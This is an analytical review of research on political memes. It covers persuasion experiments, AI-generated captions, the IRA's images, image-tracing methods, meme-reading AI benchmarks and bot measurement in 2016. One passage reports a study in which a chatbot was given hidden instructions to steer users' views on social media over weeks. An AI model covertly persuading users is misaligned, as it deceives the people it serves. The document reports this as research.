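In 2011 Danielle Henderson, an American graduate student, began adding lines of feminist theory to photographs of the actor Ryan Gosling, usually after the words "Hey girl". Two psychology doctoral students at the University of Saskatchewan later used the memes in an experiment, which Pacific Standard's *Can Feminist Ryan Gosling Really Make Men More Feminist?* describes. They recruited 99 undergraduates, 69 women and 30 men. Some saw the memes, and the others saw the same photographs without captions. All then answered questions about their feminist beliefs.

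Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the memes did not make anyone more likely to identify as a feminist. They also had no measurable effect on women's beliefs. Men who saw the memes were up to 10% more likely to agree with some radical and socialist feminist ideas, according to Pacific Standard. But the researchers' abstract, reprinted in Discover's *Scientists are actually studying Ryan Gosling memes*, reports an effect on men for radical feminism only.

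An even split would have put about 15 men in each group. The researchers compared the groups on several kinds of belief, for men and women separately, and one positive result among so many comparisons could easily be chance. They presented the work at a conference in 2014, without peer review. Dupuis and Williams cite it as evidence that memes can change beliefs, but it is very weak.

The experiment also lacked a group that read the captions without Gosling. Sarah Sangster, one of the researchers, acknowledged that they could not say whether the memes did more than "a feminist statement alone" would have. Brace and Wolfe (2025) made this comparison with different memes in two experiments, reported in *The Effects of Memes on Perceptions and Decision Making*. They found that picture and text together shifted people's perceptions and hypothetical decisions, but neither did so alone. They attribute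 this to the "gist", the simple underlying meaning that people take from a message and remember after forgetting the details. For example, a caption about refugees beside a photograph of a veteran leaves a gist that neither part contains.

### Recent tests of political memes

*Can political internet memes influence information selection of young adults?* (Zerback, Johann and Haas, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment, which recruited 584 people aged 18 to 30 in Switzerland two weeks before a national vote in February 2022. One question was whether to ban tobacco advertising that reaches children, and the other concerned a tax on the capital that companies raise. Everyone read a neutral description of the vote. One group then saw two memes about one of the questions, another saw two memes about cats or YouTube advertisements, and a third saw no memes.

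The researchers used familiar meme templates. In one, a man walking with his girlfriend turns to stare at another woman. The researchers labelled the man "Swiss Confederation", the girlfriend "Protecting children and adolescents from tobacco consumption" and the other woman "Advertising tobacco products".

People who saw the political memes rated their interest in the question 0.35 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw nothing. This is about 0.3 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The political memes also raised the perceived importance of the question by 0.27 points. But non-political cat memes raised interest by 0.22 points, so well over half of the gain may have come from seeing any meme. Zerback and colleagues suspect that the cat memes put people in a better mood.

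The memes did not change even a very easy behaviour. The researchers offered four headlines and asked which article people would like to read. Those who had seen political memes were no more likely to choose the one about the same question as the memes. Confusion may be one reason, because people felt less able to explain the political memes than the cat memes, and those who did understand the political memes were more interested in the vote. The researchers did not ask which way anyone intended to vote, so their results concern attention and do not show whether the memes persuaded anyone.

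Galipeau's *The impact of political memes* (2023), a field experiment that ran over a longer period, did measure opinion. According to crazytoms2000, a Reddit user who identified as its author, seeing left-wing or right-wing memes did not move people toward that side. The exception was that people who felt close to a party moved further from the opposing side after seeing its memes. These results suggest that memes are a poor way to convert opponents, but the IRA was often content to make Americans angrier with one another.

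Two other studies from 2026 tested whether the meme format makes a claim more credible. Aglioti Colombini, Bracciale and Quaranta (2026), in *Memes and political misinformation*, showed Italians misleading statements by politicians, either as memes or as ordinary social media posts. When the statement came from a party leader, people found the meme no more believable or engaging than the post. They were less likely to believe the same messages when they came from an ordinary user. People who liked the leader believed more of what the leader said in either format.

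*From 'just jokes' to 'biased truth'* (Yeon, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 900 people, which found that political memes were funny and engaging but lowered the credibility of the information in them, even when it was true. This fits Nabi's finding that people discount a joke. But memes that criticised elites and sided with ordinary people gained both credibility and engagement, although people noticed the bias. Much of the IRA's material took that tone, both on pages for Black readers and on pages for conservatives.

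None of these experiments found the large shifts in opinion that people feared after 2016. Memes seem better at drawing attention to a subject than at making people believe something new about it. But the evidence on whether they change beliefs is mixed, and an effect that is small on average could be larger among people who already partly agree.

### Memes made by AI

The IRA's graphics department and 4chan users made their images by hand. Language models can now write captions by the thousand, and a few researchers have compared these with captions written by people. In *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (2025), 98 people captioned popular meme pictures about work, food or sports, some alone and some with help from GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. The researchers took 150 memes from each group and added 150 that the model had captioned by itself. Another 98 people then each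 rated 50 randomly selected memes on humour, creativity and how likely they were to share them.

On average, raters scored the model's own memes higher on all three measures than memes made by people alone. Most of the advantage came from jokes about work. People who had the model's help produced more ideas than people who worked alone, but their memes scored no better. Among the top-rated memes, however, people working alone had made most of the funniest, and people working with the model had made half of the most shareable.

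In a propaganda campaign, the best images matter more than the average, because one exceptional image can outweigh thousands of decent ones, as happened on the IRA's Facebook pages. However, a model can produce so many images that its operators may find an exceptional one by trial and error.

In *Differences in Perception of Memes Based on Source*, Lai and Yao told some participants that the memes they would see were made by AI, and told others that they were made by people. The label did not change how funny or creative participants found the memes, or whether they intended to share them. Judging by the reported statistics, only about 120 people took part, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

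*It Works When It Works* reports that AI labels on political images led people to believe AI had been involved, even when it had not. But the labels did not change how true people thought the images were or how they intended to respond. An accurate label is therefore a weak defence against a misleading image, because whether AI was used does not determine whether an image is misleading.

These researchers all measured ratings and intentions, and none tested whether a political meme made by AI persuades more people than one made by a person.

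### Twelve memes, then six

Dupuis and Williams, of the University of Washington Bothell, studied what sort of person engages with political memes. Unusually, their study used two images that the IRA had circulated on Facebook before the 2016 election. They started with a Google image search and narrowed the results to 12 memes with advice from a panel of ten people who knew political memes well. The panel answered three rounds of questions, and the researchers counted 75% agreement as consensus.

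In the first survey, 203 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated the 12 memes for political leaning, humour, truth and other qualities. The researchers used the ratings to choose six memes. Four, two from each side, were about climate change, and these included both Russian memes. The fifth mocked Bernie Sanders and socialism, and the sixth mocked Trump.

The paper describes the Sanders and Trump memes as the funniest of the 12. Republicans did give the Sanders meme their highest humour score, and Democrats gave theirs to the Trump meme, but two of the discarded memes scored slightly higher across all respondents.

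On a five-point scale for truth, Republicans gave the left-leaning Russian meme 3.7 and Democrats gave it 3.5. Republicans gave the right-leaning one 3.2, while Democrats gave it 1.7. Republicans also placed the left-leaning meme near the middle of the political scale, so they may not have noticed that it was aimed at the other side.

In the second survey, 201 people said how likely they would be to like, comment on or share each of the six memes on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Reddit. They also filled in two standard questionnaires, one on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, and one on trait affect, which is how a person tends to feel in general. People with high negative affect often feel afraid, hostile or guilty, while those with high positive affect often feel cheerful and confident.

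Dupuis and Williams concluded that negative affect drives engagement among Republicans and independents, while positive affect and extraversion drive it among Democrats. Some of their correlations with sharing are below, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Trait | Republicans (44 people) | Democrats (98) | Independents (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative affect | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
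| Positive affect | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Sadness | 0.56 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Surprise | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The conclusion relies on counting significant results. Negative affect was significant in eight of nine comparisons for Republicans but three of nine for Democrats, and for positive affect the counts were reversed. Counting this way is unfair to the smaller group, because a correlation must reach about 0.30 to be significant with 44 people but only 0.20 with 98. Chance could easily produce the difference between the parties in positive affect, and for liking a meme, the correlation was higher among Republicans (0.31) than among Democrats (0.26).

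The difference in negative affect is larger but still uncertain. By a standard test, chance alone would produce a gap in sharing at least this large between Republicans and Democrats about 11% of the time. The evidence for a gap in sadness is much stronger, although that gap is one of many that could be picked out of a table of 297 correlations. Surprise correlated with sharing in all three groups, which suggests that the parties have more in common than the conclusion implies.

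The published correlations for extraversion contradict the text, possibly because of a misprint. The text states that more extraverted Democrats engage more, but the correlations for Democrats are negative, at −0.34 for sharing and −0.38 for liking. Those for independents are positive. The text also contradicts itself on anonymity. It states that the pattern on Reddit was the opposite of Facebook's, but then describes the same pattern, in which people who hide their identity less engage more.

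As one might expect, Democrats said they were more likely than Republicans to like the Trump meme, by about two points on a nine-point scale, and Republicans said they were more likely to like the Sanders meme, by nearly as much. The parties did not differ significantly in their willingness to share or comment on either meme.

More fundamentally, the researchers measured lasting traits. A generally anxious person may share more memes of every kind, frightening or not, so these correlations cannot show that a frightening meme spreads because it frightens people. Testing that would require measuring how each meme made people feel, or showing different people calm and frightening versions of the same meme.

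These studies also measured intentions to share rather than actual sharing. The two may differ because actually sharing an image puts it in front of friends and relatives. Still, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues (2020) found that the news headlines people said they would share also tended to be shared more on Twitter, with a correlation of about 0.44. This is enough to rank headlines roughly, but not to predict how many people would share one.

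### From the experiment to the feed

Voters in 2016 came across memes under very different conditions from participants in experiments, and some of the differences make the effects measured in experiments too large. The clearest difference is that participants have to look at the image, whereas someone scrolling through Facebook can pass it in under a second. Zerback and colleagues excluded people who spent fewer than four seconds on the pages with the memes. This is sensible for measuring how a meme affects someone who reads it, but it removes the people who behaved most like ordinary users.

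Most experiments also measure opinions within minutes, which inflates the estimates because opinions tend to drift back. In a pilot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 4,423 people to a chatbot with one of two hidden instructions. Whenever social media came up, one version argued that it was good for mental health and the other gave a balanced account. The first version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations while the instructions were active. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

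The effect of a meme may decay at a different rate from that of a conversation. But if the rates are similar, an image from the spring of 2016 would have had almost no direct effect left by November. Memes from the last days of the campaign, such as calls for Black readers not to vote, would have had more of their effect left on election day. Humour could be a partial exception, if Nabi's delayed effect is real.

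By contrast, experiments that show memes only once probably understate the effect on a devoted follower. Participants in Switzerland saw two memes, while a follower of Being Patriotic or Blacktivist could see several a day for months. Repetition makes claims feel more familiar and so more believable, and followers can come to trust a page more than they would a stranger's image in a survey. However, the tenth meme on a subject is unlikely to have as much effect as the first, and such followers tended to agree with the page already, which left less room to change their minds.

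Experiments usually remove the social setting as well. Medical Xpress (2018) describes a test in which people saw a prejudiced meme with either 12 likes or more than 18,000. They tended to see it as true with the higher number and as prejudiced with the lower. It seemed even truer when the likes came from their own party. Experiments that show memes without likes may therefore underestimate the effect they had online. The suspicion that the IRA bought likes also matters more, because fake reactions could have changed how real users read a post.

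Participants' awareness that they are in a study could bias the estimate in either direction. They may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, as could easily happen when a quiz about feminism follows a series of feminist memes. Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson (2019) tested this by telling some people the expected result of survey experiments, and even offering them money to conform. It made little difference, so participants' efforts to please researchers are probably a minor source of error.

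Participants' suspicion is harder to rule out, and it would make experimental effects too small. People in an experiment know that someone chose the image for a reason, while readers of Blacktivist thought they were hearing from Black activists and had less reason to be suspicious. The chatbot researchers avoided this problem by hiding their instructions, and their title indicates that eight weeks of hidden persuasion still had little effect on political views.

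## Tracing images across platforms

The images that users copied between sites in 2016 carried no record of where they came from, so researchers match copies by appearance and then use posting times to estimate which community passed an image to which. The matching is fairly reliable, but the estimates of who copied whom need much more caution.

### Matching copies and naming memes

A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image that changes only slightly when the image changes slightly. With most other codes computed from image files, changing one pixel changes the whole code. To compute the common version, pHash, software shrinks the image to a small grey square and separates its coarse patterns of light and dark from the fine detail. It keeps 64 measurements of the coarse patterns and records each as 1 if it is above the median and 0 otherwise.

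Researchers compare two hashes by counting the positions where they differ, a number called the Hamming distance. The eight-bit codes 10110010 and 10100011 differ in the fourth and eighth positions, so their distance is 2. With 64 bits, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 positions on average.

Savvas Zannettou and colleagues used this method in their 2018 study, *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*. They treated two images as variants of the same picture if their hashes differed in eight positions or fewer. The DBSCAN algorithm then built a cluster around any image with at least five such matches and added the matches of those matches, so a cluster can include images whose hashes differ in more than eight positions. The researchers print three hashes from one cluster, in which a smug-looking Pepe the Frog wears a Nazi officer's cap. Two differ in six positions,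 but the third differs from each of the others in 12, so it presumably joined the cluster through images in between.

The researchers named the clusters by comparing the most typical image from each with the galleries of Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes. Three of the researchers checked 200 of the labels and judged 89% correct. Between 63% and 69% of the images from each community had too few close matches to form a cluster, and only about 12,600 of the 63,900 clusters matched an entry in the encyclopedia.

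The method also captures little of a meme's text. A new caption on a familiar picture may barely change the coarse pattern of light and dark, so two memes with opposite messages can end up in the same cluster. One cluster, based on a photograph of the actor Keanu Reeves, matched 126 encyclopedia entries, mostly for memes that added their own text to a similar image. This helps researchers trace how a picture spread, but seriously limits what they can learn about a meme's message.

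### Estimating who copied whom

For the next step, the researchers put every posting of an image in order of time and fitted a Hawkes process, a model that the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. In this model, each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. Jin and Huang (2025), in *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks*, give the general formula, which can also be written as a sum:

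λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σⱼ Σₛ φᵢⱼ(t − s)

Here i is the community that receives the image, such as Reddit. The terms are:

- λᵢ(t) is the rate at which people in community i are expected to post the image at time t, for example in postings per hour.
- μᵢ is the background rate, which covers postings that no earlier posting in the data explains.
- Σⱼ adds up the contributions of every community j, including i itself, and Σₛ adds up all the earlier times s at which someone in j posted the image.
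- φᵢⱼ(t − s) is the extra rate that one of those earlier postings still contributes after a delay of t − s. It usually fades with time.

The weight is the extra rate added up over the whole period after a posting. A weight of 1.2 from Twitter to Reddit means that each tweet of the image leads directly to an average of 1.2 more postings on Reddit.

Once researchers have fitted the model, they can divide the credit for each posting. Suppose someone posts an image on Reddit when the background rate there is 0.1 per hour and an earlier posting on 4chan's politics board, /pol/, is adding 0.3. The total rate is 0.4, so the model gives /pol/ a 75% chance of being the cause. An hour later, someone tweets the image. If half of the rate on Twitter then comes from the Reddit posting and half from Twitter's own background, /pol/ gets three quarters of the Reddit half, or 37.5% of the credit for the tweet,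 even if the person who tweeted the image never visited 4chan.

The model uses only the times when the same picture appeared in different places, not records of anyone copying it.

### Pepe the Frog and the message boards

The cartoonist Matt Furie drew Pepe the Frog for a comic in 2005, and people shared the character online for years before it acquired a political meaning. In October 2015 Trump retweeted a picture of himself as Pepe. The Anti-Defamation League, which monitors antisemitism, later listed the frog as a hate symbol, though it said most uses were not bigoted.

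Zannettou and his colleagues collected about 160 million images posted on Twitter, Reddit, /pol/ and Gab between July 2016 and July 2017. They found 525 clusters of frog images belonging to 23 memes. Many of these had nothing to do with an election. Sad Frog expresses dismay, often with a line such as "You will never have X", and a related character called Apu Apustaja is simple-minded and speaks broken English. Smug Frog appears in some of the antisemitic images. One of these, modelled on a scene from *Jurassic Park*, shows two frogs in place of velociraptors, hunting a caricature of a Jew.

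Five of the 20 most popular memes on /pol/ were frog memes, and together they accounted for about 15% of the board's posts with labelled images. Only one of the five, Sad Frog, made Twitter's top 20, with 0.5%. Twitter users preferred Roll Safe, a man tapping his temple at his own bad idea, and Evil Kermit, who tempts Kermit the Frog to misbehave. Even the Twitter figure probably exaggerates the importance of frog memes there, because the researchers built their clusters only from images on /pol/, Gab and The_Donald, the pro-Trump forum on Reddit. The study therefore omits any meme that was popular on Twitter but never reached any of those three.

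Political memes made up about a fifth of the labelled memes. Posts with political memes peaked around the election on Reddit and /pol/, and around the second presidential debate on Twitter. The following estimates, from the Hawkes models, cover labelled images of all kinds:

| Community | Postings | Postings elsewhere per 100 of its own |
|---|---|---|
| /pol/ | 1,574,045 | 4.4 |
| Twitter | 865,885 | 5.0 |
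| Reddit, without The_Donald | 581,803 | 12.3 |
| The_Donald | 81,924 | 46.1 |
| Gab | 44,918 | 9.1 |

The_Donald was by far the most efficient source of images for its size, while very little of what people posted on /pol/ spread to other platforms. But /pol/ had so many postings that its total influence was still larger, accounting for roughly 69,000 postings elsewhere against 38,000 for The_Donald. The researchers compare /pol/ to natural selection, in which users produce a huge number of images and only the fittest spread beyond the board. This is plausible, but the way people use the board may explain part of its low efficiency. Users have to attach an image to start a thread, and they constantly reuse the same reaction pictures, which adds postings that aren't attempts to spread a meme.

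These models also estimate that about 6% of political memes on Twitter came from 4chan, the source that Douglass Mackey gave for his images. That is a much smaller share than 4chan's users liked to believe. Another 3% came from The_Donald and about 7% from the rest of Reddit, while 84% originated on Twitter itself or on sites outside the study.

### The IRA's 1.8 million images

Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2019) then applied a similar method to the IRA in *Characterizing the Use of Images in State-Sponsored Information Warfare Operations*. Twitter had released about nine million tweets from 3,600 of the agency's accounts, with 1.8 million images. The researchers grouped 753,634 of the images into 78,624 clusters, most of which contained copies of a single picture.

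Many of the images were not memes, so the researchers could not identify them using Know Your Meme. Instead, they used Google's Cloud Vision service, which searches the web for similar pictures and suggests a subject. One researcher checked 500 clusters and considered the top suggestion appropriate for 83.7% of them.

The most common subject was Russia, followed by Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump. Only 461 clusters, or 0.6%, had the label "Meme", and they contained 3,886 images. This count is surely too low, because each cluster received only one main label, and the service could easily have labeled a meme about Clinton "Hillary Clinton". But even a better count might not show that most of the images were memes. Of the tweets with an image, 62% had only the preview picture that Twitter adds automatically when someone posts a link, so in most cases the staff had not chosen an image. The IRA's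 Twitter accounts evidently relied on memes much less than its Facebook and Instagram accounts did.

Other political campaigns on Twitter have looked similar. Matatov, Naaman and Amir (2022), in *Stop the [Image] Steal*, used perceptual hashes to find the 40 most shared images in tweets about supposed fraud in the 2020 election. Only one was a meme, sixteen were text or quotations saved as pictures, and none of the photographs was manipulated.

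Joshi and Buntain (*Exploiting the Right*, 2022) tried to measure the political leaning of the Russian accounts' pictures by training software on images that American politicians had tweeted. The software rated the accounts as conservative on average, although earlier research had found their text and news links ideologically mixed. But it also rated accounts from Iranian, Chinese and Venezuelan campaigns as conservative. Zannettou's group had found that the Iranian accounts opposed Trump, so the software may have been detecting something other than ideology.

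To estimate the IRA's influence, Zannettou and colleagues looked for its pictures in their earlier collection of images from Twitter, Reddit, /pol/ and Gab. They kept 90,299 distinct images that had appeared at least five times in total and fitted a Hawkes model to each. The IRA accounts had posted these images 231,730 times.

The researchers traced 0.8% of the images' 1,904,570 appearances among other Twitter users to the IRA, or about 15,200 appearances. Dividing by the IRA's 231,730 postings gives about 6.6 appearances for every 100 postings, close to the 6.5% that the researchers report from unrounded figures. The same arithmetic works for the other communities:

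| Community | Appearances | Share traced to the IRA | Appearances per 100 IRA postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, other users | 1,904,570 | 0.8% | 6.6 |
| Reddit, without The_Donald | 421,115 | 1.6% | 2.9 |
| /pol/ | 409,026 | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| Gab | 75,361 | 2.3% | 0.7 |
| The_Donald | 72,679 | 1.8% | 0.6 |

Gab has the highest share only because it was so small. The researchers put the IRA's overall efficiency at 11.3%, or about 11 appearances elsewhere for every 100 images it posted, compared with 68.4% for The_Donald and 19.5% for the rest of Reddit. They excluded images that appeared fewer than five times, so the average for everything the IRA posted would be lower.

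Political images did about twice as well, with an efficiency of 23.7% for those related to the Democrats and 25.7% for those related to the Republicans. An earlier study by the same group had found 16.95% for news links. The researchers concluded that the trolls were better at spreading news links than images. That holds when the comparison includes non-political images, such as cars and company logos, but the political images alone had a higher efficiency than the news links.

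The researchers describe the trolls as "particularly influential and efficient" in spreading political images. That description is generous, since they traced between 0.3% and about 4% of the appearances of such images in each community to the trolls. From their models, they also estimate that people on Reddit outside The_Donald were the source of 13.8% of the IRA's postings of Republican-related images, or about 2,500, while the IRA was the source of about 1,600 postings of such images on the same part of Reddit. Reddit was also the larger source of Democratic-related images. The IRA seems to have taken more political images from Reddit than it supplied, which fits the other evidence that its staff borrowed from Americans.

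### Robert Byrd and Pizzagate

One of the IRA's pictures supplied false evidence by combining a photograph of Clinton meeting Robert Byrd, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, with a picture of Byrd in a Ku Klux Klan robe. The fact-checking site Snopes found that the picture with the robe was fake.

The story behind it was partly true. Byrd had belonged to the Klan in the 1940s and later apologised for it repeatedly. Clinton called him a mentor when he died in 2010. A caption could have made the connection honestly, but a sentence about something a senator did 70 years earlier would have shocked most readers less than seeing him in the robe. The forgery also left out his change of mind, which was the most relevant part for anyone judging Clinton. A reader who looked up the rumour would have found that Byrd had been a member, and might then have trusted the picture as well.

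The other picture had no such basis in fact. Its makers had altered Clinton's face and added a baby to suggest that she was involved in Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory that leading Democrats abused children in a Washington pizza restaurant. In December 2016 a man who believed the theory fired a rifle inside the restaurant, though nobody was hurt. The image appeals to viewers' disgust and their wish to protect a child, and those who have already heard the accusation don't need it spelled out.

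Perceptual hashing is poorly suited to finding doctored images. Adding a small object to a photograph may change only a few of the hash's 64 bits, and the software then treats the forgery as a copy of the original. Zannettou and colleagues left detecting such forgeries for later work, so their study does not show how common doctored images were.

### Problems with the estimates

The first problem is that the team's data on ordinary Twitter users came from a free stream of about 1% of all tweets. If 100 people tweeted an image, there was a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the sample included none of their tweets. The sample would usually miss the first tweet of an image, so another site could appear to have had it first.

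Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2020), in *Variation across Scales*, measured how missing tweets affect timing data. They collected a nearly complete set of tweets containing certain keywords and compared it with the portion, about 53%, that Twitter delivered through a single connection. In the partial set, the median gap between consecutive retweets rose from 22.9 to 105.7 seconds, and none of the almost 30,000 large retweet chains was complete. They did not test the 1% stream, where the gaps would be much longer. Other researchers have found that stream fairly representative for counting tweets, but a Hawkes model depends on their order and spacing.

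Sampling also distorts the efficiency figures. The IRA's tweets came from a complete archive, while everyone else's came from the 1% sample. If the sample was representative, the 15,200 tweets that the model traced to the IRA would represent about 1.5 million, and 100 IRA postings would have led to about 660 tweets, not 6.6. This is only a rough correction, because complete data would have changed the model's estimates too. The 0.8% share is a better figure to quote than the 11.3% efficiency because it is less sensitive to sampling, which reduces both the tweets traced to the IRA and the total.

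The study also leaves out Facebook and Instagram, where the IRA had its largest audiences. If someone saved a picture from Being Patriotic on Facebook and posted it on Reddit, the model would attribute the picture to Reddit. This error makes the IRA look less influential than it was.

News events can have the opposite effect. If an IRA employee and a Reddit user independently find a news agency's photograph, and the employee posts it two minutes after publication and the Reddit user after ten, the model would partly attribute the Reddit post to the IRA. Jin and Huang warn that an unobserved source like this can create false causal links between the observed communities. Zannettou and colleagues argue that the background rate accounts for outside sources. But that rate is constant in the basic model, so it can represent a steady flow of images from elsewhere but not a sudden increase on the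 night of a debate.

Link previews make this problem worse. If an IRA account and a thousand ordinary users all linked to the same article, the same picture would have appeared in all their tweets without anyone copying it. Jin and Huang propose a way to detect hidden sources, but it works only if each source leaves enough of a trace in the observed data.

Finally, much of this activity came too late to affect the election. The IRA accounts posted more images after October 2016, with a peak in August 2017, in the week before the white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. The data on influence stop before that peak, at the end of July 2017, but they still cover almost nine months after the vote and only about four before it. The researchers did not report separate figures for the two periods. Two of the Republican-related images they reproduce celebrate Trump's victory.

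These errors bias the results in different directions, and their combined effect is unknown. The studies are good evidence that the same pictures appeared in all these communities, and reasonable evidence that the IRA was a minor source of them. They are not precise enough to support comparisons as close as 23.7% and 25.7%.

### Software that reads memes

A perceptual hash identifies a picture without interpreting it. To interpret pictures, researchers now use vision-language models, which generate written answers to questions about an image. Smirnova and Makhortykh (2026), in *Strong men create good memes*, combined several newer tools to study 404,013 images from Russian far-right channels on Telegram. They replaced hashes with CLIP, a model that groups pictures by what they depict, so two different photographs of politicians in uniform can end up in the same group.

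They also had a small vision-language model write a caption for each image. The captions were literal and missed the irony. They described Putin and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, with many of the same words, such as "military" and "uniform", although the channels glorified one and ridiculed the other. One of the researchers had to look through every cluster to find out what the memes meant.

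Larger models do much better, although they still identify what a meme shows better than they explain what it means. *MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on explaining 1,253 Chinese and English memes, mostly about anime, comics and games. Each explanation had to meet about 12 requirements and failed if it missed any of them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fully explained 60.3% of the memes overall and 76.7% of those in English. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 40.9% overall, and the weakest models explained almost none.

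Gemini described everything the checklist required from the picture in 92.3% of cases, but supplied all the necessary background knowledge in only 69.7%. Every other model had a similar gap. For example, one model correctly described an ancient Chinese official holding an Oscar statuette, but did not recognise him as Zhuge Liang, a statesman mourning his rival, so it missed the joke that his grief was a performance. Web searches helped a little. With a search guided by a database of characters, Gemini's score rose to 63.9%, but it also got wrong 11.5% of the memes it had previously explained correctly.

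Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the two models grading the answers, which might have favoured it. The effect was probably small, because both graders had to approve each item and their separate rankings of the models were nearly the same.

*IRON-Meme* (Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,110 memes, mostly about American politics. The models had to identify the social groups in each meme, decide whether its author sided with them, and assign them roles such as hero, villain, fool or victim. On a subset of 214 memes, Gemini 3.6 scored 58.7 out of 100, while five untrained people averaged 49.4. The score combines the share of given answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that were found.

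The best models can already outperform an untrained reader, though the trained annotators who wrote the answer key often disagreed about the roles. Gemini's mistakes would matter in a study of propaganda. It tended to call every unflattering role a villain, which erases the difference between a meme that makes Clinton look dangerous and one that makes her look foolish. It also sometimes swapped two opponents' roles, turning an attack on one into an attack on the other. All the models did worse on groups that rarely appeared in the dataset.

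Gemini's score for roles fell from 65.2 to 61.9 when Bollici and colleagues told it how people normally use a template, although they had expected this to help. Political meme-makers often use a template against its usual meaning, so information about the convention can mislead both models and people.

Smaller models have trouble even with blunter messages. *ArPoMeme* (2026) tested three of them on 549 Arabic political memes, about 3% of which were calls to action. One model labelled every meme as a call to action. Another was right 91.6% of the time but found none of the real ones. The text-to-vote images of 2016 were also calls to action, so a moderator relying on the first model would have had to check every image by hand, and one relying on the second would probably have missed them.

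The strongest current models would probably interpret most of the IRA's English-language memes correctly, because English-language articles about the 2016 campaign explain many of the references. Researchers could use them to count the memes among the 1.8 million images again and to read the captions that perceptual hashing ignores. But this would not improve the estimates of influence, which depend on when images were posted and on tweets missing from the 1% sample.

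## Bots and cyborgs: how automation was measured

The models that trace images estimate which community passed a picture on, but not whether a person or a program posted it. Researchers outside Twitter had to infer automation from an account's public activity. In 2016 they mostly either set a limit on how often a person could plausibly post or trained software on accounts that people had already labelled as bots or humans. The best-known study of each kind attributed a little under a fifth of election tweets to bots. The similar shares offer only limited reassurance, because one study counted 4,160 bot accounts and the other 400,000.

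### Fifty posts a day

Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016) measured automation by posting frequency in *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election*, a memo published nine days after the vote. They collected 18.9 million tweets that 3.7 million users sent between November 1 and 9, each containing at least one of 47 election hashtags. They classified an account as highly automated if it averaged at least 50 of these tweets a day, or 450 over the nine days. About one in 900 accounts (4,160) met this threshold, and together they produced 17.9% of the tweets.

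The method's main advantage is that anyone with the same tweets can repeat the calculation. But it measures how active an account is, not whether software runs it. The average flagged account sent about 90 of these tweets a day, which a determined person can do by pressing the retweet button. Douglass Mackey, who posted roughly 300 times a day, could have been mistaken for a bot. The 20 busiest accounts averaged more than 1,300 tweets a day, nearly one a minute around the clock, so most of them almost certainly used software. However, they produced only about 7% of the tweets that the memo attributes to high automation. Kollanyi and colleagues acknowledge that the limit also misses bots that post slowly.

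The memo's headline finding was that the flagged accounts sent 4.9 tweets with only pro-Trump hashtags for every tweet with only pro-Clinton ones. Among all other accounts, the ratio was about 2.6 to 1. Heavy posters therefore favoured Trump more than other users did, though by less than "5:1" suggests. The hashtags were also a crude guide to opinion, because #Trump counted as pro-Trump and a critic who used it would have counted as a supporter.

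Highly automated posting fell sharply the day after the election, and the memo concludes from this that programmers had switched off their bots. But people who had spent a week campaigning on Twitter would also have had less reason to post.

### A score for each account

The other method relied mainly on BotOrNot, an Indiana University program later renamed Botometer. It learned from thousands of accounts that people had labelled as bots or humans. For a new account, it computes more than 1,000 features, such as how regularly the account posts, how many followers it has, which words it uses and whom it retweets. A large set of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about these features, then produces a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the account looks more like the bots in the training data.

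Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara of the University of Southern California used this program for the most widely cited estimate from the campaign. They collected 20.7 million tweets from about 2.8 million users between September 16 and October 21, 2016. Twitter's limits on data requests kept them from scoring everyone, so they scored the 50,000 most active accounts and called an account a bot if it scored above 0.5. This identified 7,183 accounts as bots, which had sent 2.3 million tweets, or about 18% of the tweets from the accounts tested. They assumed the same proportions among the other users and estimated that there were 400,000 bots, 15% of all users, and that these had sent 3.8 million tweets, or 19% of the total.

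Extrapolating from the 50,000 accounts to all users is hard to defend. Those accounts were less than 2% of the users, and Bessi and Ferrara chose them for being unusually active, which is itself a sign of a bot. The remaining users averaged about three tweets each in the whole period, so there is little reason to expect the same share of bots among them. The 7,183 bots identified in the sample is therefore a much better figure to quote than 400,000.

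Bessi and Ferrara could infer from hashtags which candidate some of the accounts supported. Flagged accounts favoured Trump by 1,867 to 590, or 3.2 to 1, compared with 2.4 to 1 among unflagged accounts. As in the Oxford memo, much of the imbalance among apparent bots also existed among apparent people. Tweets from pro-Trump bots were the most positive in the collection, according to a program that scores the tone of words. Many of the examples were retweets of the campaign and its supporters, so the bots may have been repeating other people's enthusiasm.

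Users retweeted accounts flagged as bots about as readily as they retweeted one another, but seldom replied to them. If the labels are roughly right, bots in 2016 could spread a message but were poor at engaging people in conversation.

### The people who built the bots

Neither method reveals who ran an account or why. For *Computational Propaganda in the United States of America* (2017), Woolley and Guilbeault spent about nine months doing fieldwork among campaign staff, consultants and people who built bots. A Republican National Committee employee, whom they call Jane, told them that campaigns at every level used bots, but she thought using them was a waste of money because "likes and retweets don't equal votes".

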